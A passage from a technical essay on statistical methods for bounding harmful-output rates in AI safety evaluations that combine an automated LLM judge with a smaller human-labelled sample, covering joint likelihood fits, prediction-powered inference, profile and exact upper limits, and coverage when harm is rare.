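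ln L = [(k + n₁₁ + n₀₁) ln p + (N − k + n₁₀ + n₀₀) ln(1 − p)] + [n₁₁ ln a + n₀₁ ln(1 − a)] + [n₁₀ ln c + n₀₀ ln(1 − c)].

Each bracket is the log-likelihood of an ordinary binomial proportion, and no unknown appears in more than one bracket. The best estimate of p is the flagged share in the two samples combined. The best estimate of a is the harmful share among the flagged outputs that people labelled, and the best estimate of c is the harmful share among the unflagged ones. Every harmful output is either flagged or unflagged, so

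θ = pa + (1 − p)c,

and putting in the three estimates gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the harm rate without any numerical search.

The quantity a is the judge's precision, which an evaluator can't apply to outputs with a different harm rate. A random control subset has the same harm rate as the judge-only sample, so the precision measured on it applies to that sample too. With a separate control sample, a and c would describe the wrong population and the formula would fail. In that case, the likelihood would peak at the Rogan–Gladen estimate, provided that estimate lies between 0 and 1, because three unknowns can match three observed proportions exactly.

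Consider an evaluation with these counts:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human label: harmless | 27 | 953 | 980 |
| Judge-only | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |

The judge flagged 945 of the 21,000 outputs, so p is 4.5%. Labellers found 18 of 45 flagged outputs harmful, so a is 40%. They found 2 of 955 unflagged outputs harmful, so c is about 0.21%. About 378 of the 945 flagged outputs and about 42 of the 20,055 unflagged ones should therefore be harmful. That makes 420 harmful outputs in 21,000, a harm rate of 2.0%. The estimate of 42 missed outputs is based on only two that labellers found.

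The three proportions have independent errors in large samples, so the variance of the estimate is approximately

(a − c)² p(1 − p)/21,000 + p² a(1 − a)/45 + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/955.

The terms are 0.003, 0.108 and 0.020 squared percentage points. They sum to 0.131, which gives a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the two proportions estimated from human labels. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 2.0%, but with a standard error of 0.44 points.

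### Computing the profile and reading off the limit

Although the estimate has a closed form, the upper limit doesn't, because many combinations of p, a and c give the same θ. An evaluator can find the limit in five steps:

1. Compute the best estimate θ̂ and the value of ln L there.
2. Choose a candidate θ above θ̂.
3. Holding θ fixed, search for the t and f that make ln L as large as possible.
4. Compute q(θ), which is twice the drop in ln L from its overall maximum.
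5. Repeat with other candidates until q(θ) = 2.71. That candidate is the 95% upper limit.

Hársfalvi's program does the search with a general-purpose optimiser. It works with the log-odds of each rate, ln[x/(1 − x)], which keeps the rates between 0 and 1. It then finds the limit by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. The same steps work for a separate control sample if the evaluator uses the other log-likelihood.

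For the example, the scan gives these values:

| Candidate θ | Best-fitting t | Best-fitting f | q(θ), joint fit | q(θ), human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.90 | 2.76% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3% | 0.89 | 2.53% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.5% | 0.88 | 2.39% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2.63% | 0.87 | 2.31% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.8% | 0.86 | 2.22% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The joint fit reaches 2.71 at a harm rate of about 2.63%, while the human labels alone reach it at about 2.82%. As the candidate harm rate rises, the best-fitting false-positive rate falls, because the number of flags in the judge-only sample is nearly fixed, and if more of them are correct, fewer can be false alarms. A false-positive rate of 2.31% would produce about 23 false alarms among the control sample's 980 harmless outputs. Labellers found 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the human labels don't rule out that rate.

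Fixing t at 0.90 and f at 2.76% would shrink the standard error from 0.36 to 0.16 percentage points and lower the upper limit to about 2.3%, but only because it ignores the uncertainty in both rates.

The design of the control sample also affects the upper limit. If the same 1,000 labelled outputs had come from a separate control sample, the estimate would still be 2.0%, but its standard error would be 0.63 percentage points and the upper limit about 3.02%. That is higher than the 2.82% from a random subset without any judge, because a separate sample provides information about θ only through the judge's error rates.

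The example's counts are also the Asimov data set for θ = 2%, t = 0.9 and f = 2.76%. If those were the true values, 2.63% would be roughly the median upper limit across repeated evaluations.

### Double sampling, 1970 to 2026

A. Tenenbein published the random-subset model in 1970 under the name double sampling. A cheap device that makes mistakes classifies a large sample, and an expensive, error-free device classifies a random part of it. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, applied the idea to official statistics in Norway. Administrative registers recorded whether each person belonged to the labour force, but the records could be out of date or use a different definition. Quarterly interviews gave more accurate answers for a sample of people. Swensen grouped the sample by register status, found the share of each group who were in the labour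 force according to the interviews, and weighted these shares by each group's size in the full registers.

That calculation is pa + (1 − p)c, with the register as the judge and the interviews as the human labels. Swensen credits Tenenbein with showing that it is the maximum-likelihood estimate and deriving its large-sample variance, which depends on the squared correlation between the two classifications.

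Later papers developed intervals for such data. *Confidence intervals for a binomial parameter based on binary data* (Boese, Young and Stamey, 2006) treated the case in which the cheap device makes only false-positive errors. *Confidence interval construction for disease prevalence based on partial validation series* (Tang, Qiu and Poon, 2012) developed 12 methods for the case in which only some patients have a gold-standard result. Some of the 12 were based on the likelihood-ratio test, which also underlies the profile limit. Most of the methods performed satisfactorily, but coverage was generally better for intervals based on the score test, which uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the candidate value, and on one version of the Wald test. A Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binomial proportion using one-sample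 misclassified binary data* (2015) compared a simple Wald interval with a modified one in simulations, and only the modified one had coverage close to the intended level.

In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues applied the same model to language-model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, without citing Tenenbein. They wrote down the joint likelihood for θ and the judge's two error rates and compared it with the other methods evaluators use.

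### How the joint fit compares with prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the flagged share in the judge-only sample and subtracts the judge's average error in the control sample. In the example, the judge flagged 45 of the 1,000 control outputs and labellers found 20 harmful, so the judge overstated the harm rate by 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 4.5% flagged in the judge-only sample gives 2.0%. PPI doesn't need estimates of t or f, and its correction is right on average even though false alarms and misses partly cancel.

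PPI++ starts from the human labels instead and adjusts them:

θ̂ = (harmful share in the control sample) + λ × (flagged share in the judge-only sample − flagged share in the control sample).

If the judge flags more of the judge-only sample than of the control sample, the control sample probably contained slightly too few harmful outputs by chance, and the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. Chen and colleagues give the value that minimises the variance, which in the notation used here is

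λ = (a − c) × N/(N + n),

where n is the size of the control sample. In the example this is 0.398 × 20/21 ≈ 0.38. Ordinary PPI uses a weight of 1, as though every extra flag meant an extra harmful output, but only about 40% of flagged outputs are harmful.

The best-tuned PPI++ gives the same estimate as the joint fit if the evaluator computes λ from the control sample's own a and c. The harmful share in the control sample equals c + (a − c) times the flagged share there, and the joint estimate equals c + (a − c) times the flagged share in both samples combined. The difference between the combined and control flagged shares is N/(N + n) times the difference between the judge-only and control flagged shares. Multiplying this by a − c gives the PPI++ adjustment.

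Chen and colleagues derive the equivalence from the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate in large samples, and the efficient one has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve. The resulting estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that an output with that verdict is harmful and averages those chances over all outputs. It then adds the average error in the human-labelled sample, where each error is the human label minus the estimated chance. For yes-or-no labels, the errors cancel within the flagged and unflagged groups, so the estimate is again pa + (1 − p)c.

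The joint fit reaches the minimum variance because its three parameters can describe any relationship between two yes-or-no labels. It therefore makes no assumption about that relationship that could be wrong, and PPI++ gains nothing by not modelling the judge. The equivalence doesn't extend to judges that give graded scores. PPI++ then assumes a straight-line relationship between the score and the truth, and a likelihood needs extra assumptions about how the two are related.

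The next table shows the methods' results for the example. The last column shows what the estimate would be if the judge had flagged 1,000 instead of 900 of the 20,000 judge-only outputs, with the human-labelled counts unchanged.

| Method | Standard error with 900 flags | Estimate with 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 points | 2.00% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.63 points | 2.57% |
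| PPI | 0.55 points | 2.50% |
| Tuned PPI++ or joint fit | 0.36 points | 2.19% |

All four methods give 2.0% with 900 flags. With 1,000 flags, the flagged share rises by half a percentage point, and Rogan–Gladen and PPI attribute the whole rise to harm. The joint fit attributes less than half of it to harm, because it also uses the direct count of 20 harmful outputs in 1,000. Rogan–Gladen takes only t and f from the control sample and discards that count. Discarding it is unavoidable when the control sample is separate, but wastes information when the sample is a random subset.

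Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is informative but imperfect. In this example, both are less precise than the human labels alone. The tuned methods can't do worse than the human labels alone in large samples, because they can give the judge a weight of zero if it doesn't help.

Rogan–Gladen and the joint fit differ most when the judge is poor. Rogan–Gladen divides by t − f, so it magnifies errors when t and f are close. Fiedler tested a judge on answers to biology questions and, for one model's answers, estimated t − f at only 0.09, which multiplies errors by about 11. (The judge marked answers as correct or incorrect, but t − f is the same whichever label counts as positive.) In the joint fit, a − c shrinks towards zero as t − f does, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels.

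Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations. They generated 2,000 outputs at a time, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and computed 90% intervals. Intervals from PPI++ and from the efficient influence function were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. The joint fit gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++. For the least accurate judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the best ones.

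They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and had two language models judge the same comparisons. With labels for a tenth of each dataset, or about 40 to 50 comparisons, the three equivalent methods gave intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, with coverage near 90%. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. The rates in these experiments were much higher than those in most safety evaluations. The lowest simulated rate was 10%, and the Chatbot Arena rates were near 50%.

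### What a profile likelihood adds

The joint fit and tuned PPI++ have the same estimate and variance, so the profile likelihood matters only for the limits. A limit of the form θ̂ + 1.645σ would be 2.60% in the example. Chen and colleagues compute their intervals on the log-odds scale and transform them back, which would give an upper limit of 2.69%. The profile limit is between these, at 2.63%. Applying the same rule below the estimate gives a 95% lower limit of 1.44%, so the profile extends 0.56 points below the estimate and 0.63 above it. This asymmetry is expected because a small harm rate has less room below it than above it. The limits differ only slightly here, and we can't tell from these differences alone which rule has the best coverage.

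The profile likelihood also covers only harm rates from 0 to 1, whereas a plain Wald interval around one harmful output in 1,000 would extend below zero. The physics software that Baak and colleagues describe similarly forces the predicted signal and background to be positive. With a separate control sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be negative. When it is, the constrained fit puts θ at zero and still yields an upper limit.

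A likelihood is also easy to extend, because independent data add terms to its logarithm. An evaluator might know that a judge makes more mistakes on long conversations than on short ones. Shen and colleagues handle this kind of variation by dividing outputs into groups, called strata, according to the judge's confidence. Each stratum i has its own harm rate θᵢ, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, and the overall harm rate is

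θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of all outputs in stratum i. To compute an upper limit, the evaluator holds this weighted sum at a candidate value and maximises over everything else. The strata correspond to the separate regions of a physicist's simultaneous fit.

The strata can also share parameters. If an evaluator has good reason to believe that t is the same in every stratum but f isn't, they can use a single t in all the terms. An evaluator with both a random control subset and an older separate sample can fit both at once, with the older sample informing only t and f. PPI++ has no equally direct way to use such knowledge. Shen and colleagues go further and confine t and f to ranges estimated from the human labels, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

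With only two harmful outputs among the unflagged ones that people labelled, no statistical method, including the profile likelihood, can precisely estimate the share of harm that the judge misses. The fit would also produce a limit without any sign of trouble if the outputs were not independent, or if a separate control sample came from a model on which the judge behaves differently. The threshold of 2.71 is itself a large-sample result, so it may be inaccurate with only two such outputs.

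### Has anyone published the full treatment?

A full physics treatment of a judge-scored evaluation would combine the joint likelihood with a one-sided profile limit, predict that limit from an Asimov data set, and protect against limits that are too strong when the count falls below the background. Two arXiv searches for profile-likelihood or likelihood-ratio limits on judge-scored rates found no paper that does this. The searches didn't cover journals or companies' internal documents, so they are only weak evidence that no such treatment exists.

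Most of the parts exist separately. Chen and colleagues use the joint likelihood but compute intervals from the standard error. Shen and colleagues also use it, and their main results concern the bias, variance and mean squared error of the estimates. *Noisy but Valid* estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and then tests whether a model meets a required standard, while controlling the chance of wrongly certifying it. Repeating such a test for every possible standard and keeping the harm rates it fails to reject would give an upper limit, though not one based on a profile likelihood.

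Hársfalvi's interval for disease prevalence is the closest match in method. It profiles over both error rates and has a one-sided option, but it is designed for a separate control sample. Its coverage also needed a correction, because without one a nominal 95% interval could contain the true value less than 90% of the time when the diagnostic test was almost perfect.

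## Whether the limit holds when harmful outputs are rare

The profile limit's threshold of 2.71 comes from Wilks' theorem, which requires a sample large enough for the log-likelihood to be almost a parabola near its peak. The true rate must also be a few standard errors above zero, so that the estimate can fall below the true rate as well as above it.

Both conditions fail when harmful outputs are rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 human-labelled outputs include one harmful output on average, and 37% of the time they include none. Adding 20,000 verdicts from the judge does not fix this, because the approximation needs enough harmful outputs with human labels, however large the total sample is.

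However, when the upper limit falls below the true rate too often, the cause is small counts rather than a rate close to zero. *Asymptotic distribution for two-sided tests with lower and upper boundaries* (Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues, 2012) derives the correct thresholds near a boundary for samples large enough that the estimate is Gaussian. For a two-sided 95% interval, the threshold falls from the usual 3.84 to 2.71 at the boundary, so keeping 3.84 there gives an interval that contains the true rate more than 95% of the time.

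### When labellers find nothing harmful

Suppose people label n outputs and find none of them harmful. The log-likelihood from these labels is n ln(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = 0, where it equals zero. Therefore

q(θ) = −2n ln(1 − θ) ≈ 2nθ.

When a sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the harmful rate θ is approximately 2nθ, a straight line instead of a parabola. It reaches 2.71 at θ = 1.35/n, which is the profile limit. The exact limit, from the rule of three, is 3.0/n, more than twice as high.

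If the true harm rate is just above 1.35/n, the chance of finding no harmful outputs is e^(−1.35), or about 26%. The profile limit is then below the true rate, so its coverage is about 74%. As the harm rate rises, labellers are less likely to find no harmful outputs, and coverage climbs to 97%. It drops again once the true rate passes 3.65/n, the profile limit after finding one harmful output. The table gives the two limits for several counts and the coverage when the true rate is just above the profile limit.

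| Harmful outputs found | Profile limit | Exact limit | Coverage just above the profile limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35/n | 3.00/n | 74% |
| 1 | 3.65/n | 4.74/n | 88% |
| 2 | 5.30/n | 6.30/n | 90% |
| 5 | 9.63/n | 10.5/n | 92% |
| 20 | 28.3/n | 29.1/n | 93% |

The shortfall is small enough for many purposes when the human-labelled sample contains 20 harmful outputs. But at a harm rate of 0.1%, finding 20 takes about 20,000 human labels.

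One might hope that the judge's verdicts would help. With a random control subset they add almost nothing when labellers find no harm, as the version of the likelihood with three separate proportions shows. Recall that a is the harmful share among flagged outputs, c is the harmful share among unflagged ones, and θ = pa + (1 − p)c. If every human label is "harmless", the terms for a and c reduce to

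n₀₁ ln(1 − a) + n₀₀ ln(1 − c) ≈ −(n₀₁a + n₀₀c).

If the judge flags the same share p of the control sample as of the judge-only sample, then n₀₁ = np and n₀₀ = n(1 − p). The right-hand side becomes −n[pa + (1 − p)c], which is −nθ. The likelihood therefore depends on the total amount of harm but hardly at all on how that harm divides between flagged and unflagged outputs, so it leaves t unconstrained.

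For example, suppose the judge flags 2% of all outputs, and people label 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flagged, and find no harm. Suppose also that the true harm rate is 0.1%. If the judge catches all harm (t = 1), then 5% of flagged outputs are harmful, and the chance that all 20 labelled ones are harmless is 36%. If it catches none (t = 0), about 0.1% of unflagged outputs are harmful, and the chance that all 980 labelled ones are harmless is 37%. These chances are nearly equal, so the labels can't distinguish a judge that catches all harm from one that catches none. The profile fit can therefore set t = f, which makes the verdicts uninformative, so the joint limit is the same 1.35/n as for human labels alone and has the same poor coverage.

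Even proof that t = 1, meaning that all harmful outputs are flagged, would lower the upper limit on harmful outputs only from 0.30% to 0.28%. The 0.30% comes from the 1,000 human labels without any judge. The 0.28% is the 2% of outputs that are flagged multiplied by 13.9%, the exact upper limit on a when all 20 labelled outputs in the flagged group are harmless.

A separate control sample can include plenty of known harmful outputs, which solves the problem of estimating the true-positive rate, t. But the false-positive rate, f, must still be very low and precisely known. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1% gives a measured rate that is 90% too high. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless outputs with no false positives.

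### What coverage studies have found

Chen and colleagues ran simulations for language-model judges only at harm rates of 10% or higher, so their results can't show how the limits behave when harm is rare. The closest evidence comes from early surveys of COVID-19 antibodies, done when few people had been infected and the tests' error rates were uncertain. Data from these surveys have the same structure as data from a judge-scored evaluation with a separate control sample.

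*Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) bases its simulations on a survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,300 people tested positive. The test had given 2 positives among 401 blood samples from before the pandemic, and 103 among 122 samples from confirmed patients. In the terms used here, the flagged share is 1.5%, f is about 0.5%, t is about 0.84 and the estimated "harm rate" is 1.2%. The table shows how often nominal 95% two-sided intervals contained the true value, and their average length.

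| Method | Coverage | Length compared with Wald |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.4% | – |
| Profile likelihood, standard threshold | 92.7% | 4% shorter |
| Profile likelihood, simulated threshold | 94.6% | 2% shorter |
| Exact, by searching a grid | 99.8% | 40–45% longer |
| Separate exact limits, combined | 100.0% | 46% longer |

The profile likelihood interval included the true rate of harmful outputs more often than the Wald interval did, but still less often than it should have. Simulating the threshold instead of assuming it brought coverage almost to the intended level.

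In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues studied the same survey and varied the false-positive rate between 0 and 3%. Coverage of the Wald interval fell as low as 88.6% with 371 known negatives but stayed between 94% and 97% with 3,324, although the survey was no larger. This suggests that human-labelled harmless outputs matter more to an evaluator than additional judge verdicts.

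Hársfalvi corrected the profile interval by averaging the limit for an extreme count, such as zero, with the limit for the next count. Hársfalvi tested the correction in 5,625 settings, with true rates as low as 0.5%, and coverage was below 94% in only 27. If labellers find nothing harmful in a random subset of n outputs, the correction would raise the upper limit from 1.35/n to 2.5/n, but coverage could still fall to 92%.

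Physicists have reported better results, but under easier conditions. Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, simulated a signal of 0 to 10 events over a background of 0 to 10. They estimated the background from a control region 3.5 times as large as the signal region, and the efficiency from 100 simulated events. Across about 600 combinations, with 10,000 repetitions each, nominal 90% profile intervals had good coverage, with only slight shortfalls. The intervals needed a special rule for zero counts, which extrapolates from the limits for counts of one and two. Without it, coverage fell below 68% in some cases.

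The binomial efficiency in this study closely resembles a true-positive rate measured on 100 harmful outputs. The background is less similar, because the study's control sample is 3.5 times the size of its main sample, while in the earlier evaluation, with 20,000 judge-only outputs and 1,000 labelled ones, the control sample is about one twentieth the size of the main sample.

A two-sided 90% interval can also reach its stated coverage when the matching 95% upper limit does not. Both use the same threshold of 2.71. When the signal is near zero, the lower end of the interval is zero and can't miss, so the upper end can miss 10% of the time, instead of 5%, without the interval's coverage falling below 90%. If labellers find nothing harmful, the extrapolation Rolke and colleagues use gives an upper limit of about 2.0/n, which can have coverage as low as 86%.

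Porter reports in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* that, in simulations for the BaBar experiment, profile intervals had close to their nominal 68% coverage with as few as two expected signal events and half a background event. Porter similarly cautions that intervals with higher confidence may behave differently.

Intervals can also be too narrow when counts are large. Alexe, Bendavid and colleagues (2024), in *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples*, simulated a dataset of two million events spread over 200 bins. The signal and background had almost the same distribution, differing by 3% in half the bins, and the physicists modelled both from a simulated sample as large as the data. Nominal 68.3% profile intervals contained the true value only 45% to 47% of the time, even though the likelihood allowed for the simulation's random errors. The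 fit treated some of the noise in the simulated sample as real differences between signal and background, which made the measurement look more precise than it was. Coverage recovered when the simulated sample was 40 times as large as the data.

These numbers come from a fit with about 400 nuisance parameters, so they don't carry over to a basic judge model, which has two. The danger is most likely to arise when t and f are nearly equal, or when an evaluator divides the outputs into many strata and estimates each stratum's error rates from a few labels.

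Studies of double sampling, in which the control sample is a random subset, disagree on which approximate interval is best. Lee's *Confidence Intervals for the Difference of Binomial Proportions* compared two groups measured with false positives only. The Wald interval missed the true difference too often, and the score interval did well. *Topics in interval estimation for two problems using double sampling*, a dissertation, ranked the intervals differently for the rate of a Poisson process. The Wald interval was the best overall when the error-prone measurement produced both false positives and false negatives, and the profile interval was the best when it produced only false negatives. Rolke and colleagues recommend a new coverage study whenever the profile method is applied to a new problem, which seems right for judge-scored evaluations where harm is rare.

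### When the judge flags fewer outputs than expected

When f is estimated from a separate control sample, the corrected harm rate is negative if the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than the estimated f. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which audited language models that recommend products and used a judge to identify recommended titles that weren't in the catalogue. For films, the judge flagged 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the recommendations from four models. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of these rates were below zero.

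Ravikumar attributes the negative estimates to having only three non-existent films among the human labels. But the audit's published error figures imply that the judge got all three right and wrongly flagged one of the 40 films that did exist. That gives a false-positive rate (f) of 2.5%, which made the estimates negative because it is higher than three of the four flagged shares. The 2.5% is probably too high, because Ravikumar chose titles for labelling partly by the judge's verdict. About 9% of the labelled films had been flagged, compared with less than 3% of all film recommendations.

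Llama 3.3, the model with the lowest rate, shows how different rules handle such data. The judge flagged about 18 of the model's 3,000 film recommendations. For simplicity, the 95% upper limits below assume that t is 1, that the recommendations are independent and that the labels are an ordinary separate control sample.

| Rule | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| f fixed at 2.5%, exact Poisson limit | −1.7% |
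| f fixed at 2.5%, CLs | 0.13% |
| f free, unbounded profile likelihood | 0.37% |
| f free, bounded profile likelihood | 0.54% |
| f free, CLs | about 0.7% |
| Every flag treated as correct | 0.89% |

When the estimate of θ is negative, the unbounded profile likelihood method measures the drop in ln L from the peak at that estimate. The bounded version measures it from the best fit with θ at or above zero. ln L is lower there, so a candidate θ has to fit worse before the drop reaches the threshold, and the upper limit is higher. The increase is often modest. In an example from Rolke and colleagues, with 2 observed events and 3 expected from background, the bound at zero raises the upper limit from 3.35 to 3.6 events.

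To apply CLs with f free, one finds the best-fitting value of f with harm and again without it, calculates the probability of a result this low in each case, and divides the probability with harm by the probability without it. The resulting limit is about 0.7%, which is above the flagged share of 0.6%. This is sensible because a single false alarm is the only evidence that any flags are wrong.

With the false-positive rate f fixed at 2.5%, CLs gives a positive but misleading number. If that rate were correct, the judge should have flagged about 75 existing films, and the chance of 18 or fewer flags would be about 3 in 10¹⁵. Although CLs protects against an unlucky count, it doesn't protect against a wrong false-positive rate.

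The usual objection to CLs is that its limits cover the true value more often than the stated confidence level. With a known background, the limit is never below 3.0 expected signal events, so it always covers a true signal smaller than that. With 10 expected background events and a true signal of 5, its coverage is 99.7%. A developer with a very safe model would need more data than the stated confidence level requires. Porter objects more generally to imposing physical bounds when reporting a measurement, because the bounds can obscure an unlikely result and make it harder to combine with other results.

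For a safety claim, a limit that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. CLs gives the most extra coverage where the evaluation has little power to detect harm. An evaluator can meet Porter's objection by publishing the raw counts as well. Rolke and colleagues also recommend quoting the average upper limit the experiment would give with no signal. A reader could then see whether a low limit came from a sensitive evaluation or from luck.

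### Limits that hold with small counts

An evaluator can avoid the large-sample threshold by simulating the evaluation. Because the result depends on the unknown error rates, the simulation has to cover every plausible combination of them. The method of Cai and colleagues, adapted to an upper limit on the harm rate, has these steps:

1. Use the human labels and verdicts to find ranges that almost certainly contain the nuisance parameters, for example exact 99.9% intervals, and add up their error probabilities.
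2. Choose a candidate harm rate θ and lay a grid over the combinations of t and f within those ranges.
3. At each grid point, simulate many evaluations with those true values and compute q(θ) for each one.
4. Find the share of simulated evaluations in which q(θ) is at least as large as in the real data. Take the largest such share over the whole grid.
5. Add the error probability from step 1. If the total is at most 5%, reject the candidate.
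6. Repeat for other candidates. The upper limit is the largest one that survives.

This removes the error in the profile limit when labellers find no harmful outputs. At θ = 3.0/n, labellers have a 5% chance of finding none, in which case q(θ) is 6.0. So the threshold there should be about 6.0 instead of 2.71, and the limit returns to roughly 3.0/n, plus a little for the error probability in step 1.

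Cai and colleagues report that computing one interval takes about half a minute on a desktop computer. Their test statistic has a simple formula, the estimate's distance from the candidate value divided by its standard error. Computing q(θ) takes longer because each simulated evaluation needs its own numerical search. The exact interval can be wider than one from an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data at the estimated rates. The difference depends on how well the labels determine f. In the Santa Clara data, with 371 known negatives, the upper end was 2.06% for the exact interval and 1.93% for the bootstrap. With 3,324 known negatives, the upper ends were 1.87% and 1.84%.

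A grid can miss the worst combination if that combination lies between two grid points. In one of Cai and colleagues' settings, nominally exact intervals had coverage of 93.2%, perhaps for this reason or because of simulation noise. DiCiccio and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating a bound that holds for every combination inside each cell of the grid. In their example, this made the average interval 40% longer than the Wald interval, rather than 35% longer.

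Shortcuts in the calculation can lower coverage. The simulated threshold that gave 94.6% coverage in the antibody example used only the best-fitting nuisance parameters at each candidate rate. The same shortcut gave about 48% coverage, instead of 68.3%, in Alexe and colleagues' main example. Cai and colleagues tried fixing some rates at their overall estimates. With 371 known negatives, fixing only the true-positive rate kept coverage at about 95% or above, which makes sense because errors in that rate matter little when the condition is rare. Fixing the flagged share as well reduced coverage to 46% when the test produced no false positives.

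Statisticians have also built exact intervals for double sampling. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Exact Interval Estimation for Three Parameters Subject to False Positive Misclassification*, found that existing intervals did not reach their nominal coverage. They start from score tests, estimate the nuisance parameter to get a p-value, and then maximise over the parameter's possible values to guarantee coverage. After a further refinement, their interval has a shorter total length than the other exact intervals they considered. The method assumes that the error-prone measurement, here the judge, never misses a positive. If the judge misses harmful outputs, the limit would apply only to the harm it can detect.

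The simplest guaranteed method needs no simulation. It sets a separate exact limit on each unknown rate and splits the 5% error probability among them. With a separate control sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is highest when p is high and t and f are low. An evaluator therefore computes an upper limit for p and lower limits for t and f, each with an error probability of 1.67%, and puts all three into the formula. The chance that at least one of these limits is wrong is at most 5%.

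In the earlier example, the judge flagged 900 of 20,000 outputs in the judge-only sample, and it flagged 18 of 20 harmful and 27 of 980 harmless outputs in the control sample. The three limits are p ≤ 4.82%, t ≥ 66.4% and f ≥ 1.76%, which give

θ ≤ (4.82% − 1.76%)/(66.4% − 1.76%) ≈ 4.7%.

The profile limit for the same data was 3.02%. The guaranteed limit is more than 50% higher because the method assumes that all three rates take their least favourable values at once. The increase would be far larger in the film audit. With three correct verdicts out of three, t could still be as low as 29%. If the evaluator also allows f to be zero and splits the error equally between p and t, the limit for Llama 3.3 becomes 3.2%.

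With a random control subset, the same approach sets upper limits on p, a and c. For the earlier counts, the resulting upper limit on the harm rate is 3.5%, compared with an exact limit of 2.9% from the human labels alone (20 harmful outputs in 1,000). An evaluator who wants a simple guarantee from a random subset would therefore do better to use the human labels alone.

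## How much the judge helps, and which outputs humans should label

In the example with 1,000 human labels, adding 20,000 judge verdicts lowered the upper limit only from 2.82% to 2.63%, even with the joint fit. Human labels are the expensive part of an evaluation, so an evaluator needs to know how many a judge can replace and which outputs are worth labelling.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

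If people label n random outputs and there is no judge, the estimated harm rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. Verdicts on N further outputs reduce it. Shen and colleagues show that in large samples the joint fit has variance

[θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − (N/(N + n))ρ²].

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. It is 0 if the verdict carries no information about the label and 1 if the two always agree. It depends on the harm rate as well as on the judge:

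ρ² = (t − f)²θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)].

In the example, ρ² is about 0.35 and N/(N + n) is 20/21, so the verdicts cut the variance by a third. This lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.36 percentage points, as we found earlier.

As the number of verdicts grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1, so each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without a judge. The table gives this maximum for a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02.

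| Harm rate | Precision | ρ² | Maximum worth of one human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 0.72 | 3.6 labels |
| 1% | 31% | 0.27 | 1.4 labels |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.04 | 1.04 labels |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.004 labels |

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator with human labels for 1,000 randomly chosen outputs would gain as much from 40 more such labels as from a billion verdicts by the automated judge.

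The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the correlation using a and c, the harmful shares among flagged and unflagged outputs:

ρ² = (t − f)(a − c).

The first gap is 0.88 for this judge at every harm rate. The second shrinks as harm becomes rarer, because false alarms increasingly outnumber correct flags and a falls towards zero. When harm is rare, ρ² is roughly t times the precision. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the verdicts would double the value of each human label only if more than half of the flags were correct, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.07% or less.

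In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that no unbiased estimator can beat the maximum of 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. The model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are good, or 1 − θ in a safety evaluation. The judge's accuracy is the share of outputs on which it agrees with people, and the theorem assumes this is at least 50%.

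The proof is short when t is above f. The judge disagrees with people on a share θ(1 − t) + f(1 − θ) of outputs. If that share is at least θ, then f(1 − θ) is at least tθ, so at least half of the flags are false alarms. The precision a and ρ² are then both at most one half. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, this is the case at every harm rate below about 2.2%.

When a model is very safe, therefore, few judges are accurate enough to save more than half of the human labels. If 99.9% of the model's outputs are harmless, the judge must disagree with people on fewer than one output in 1,000 to do so. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer errors than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without a judge. For each label to be worth ten at a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge must err on at most one output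 in 5,000.

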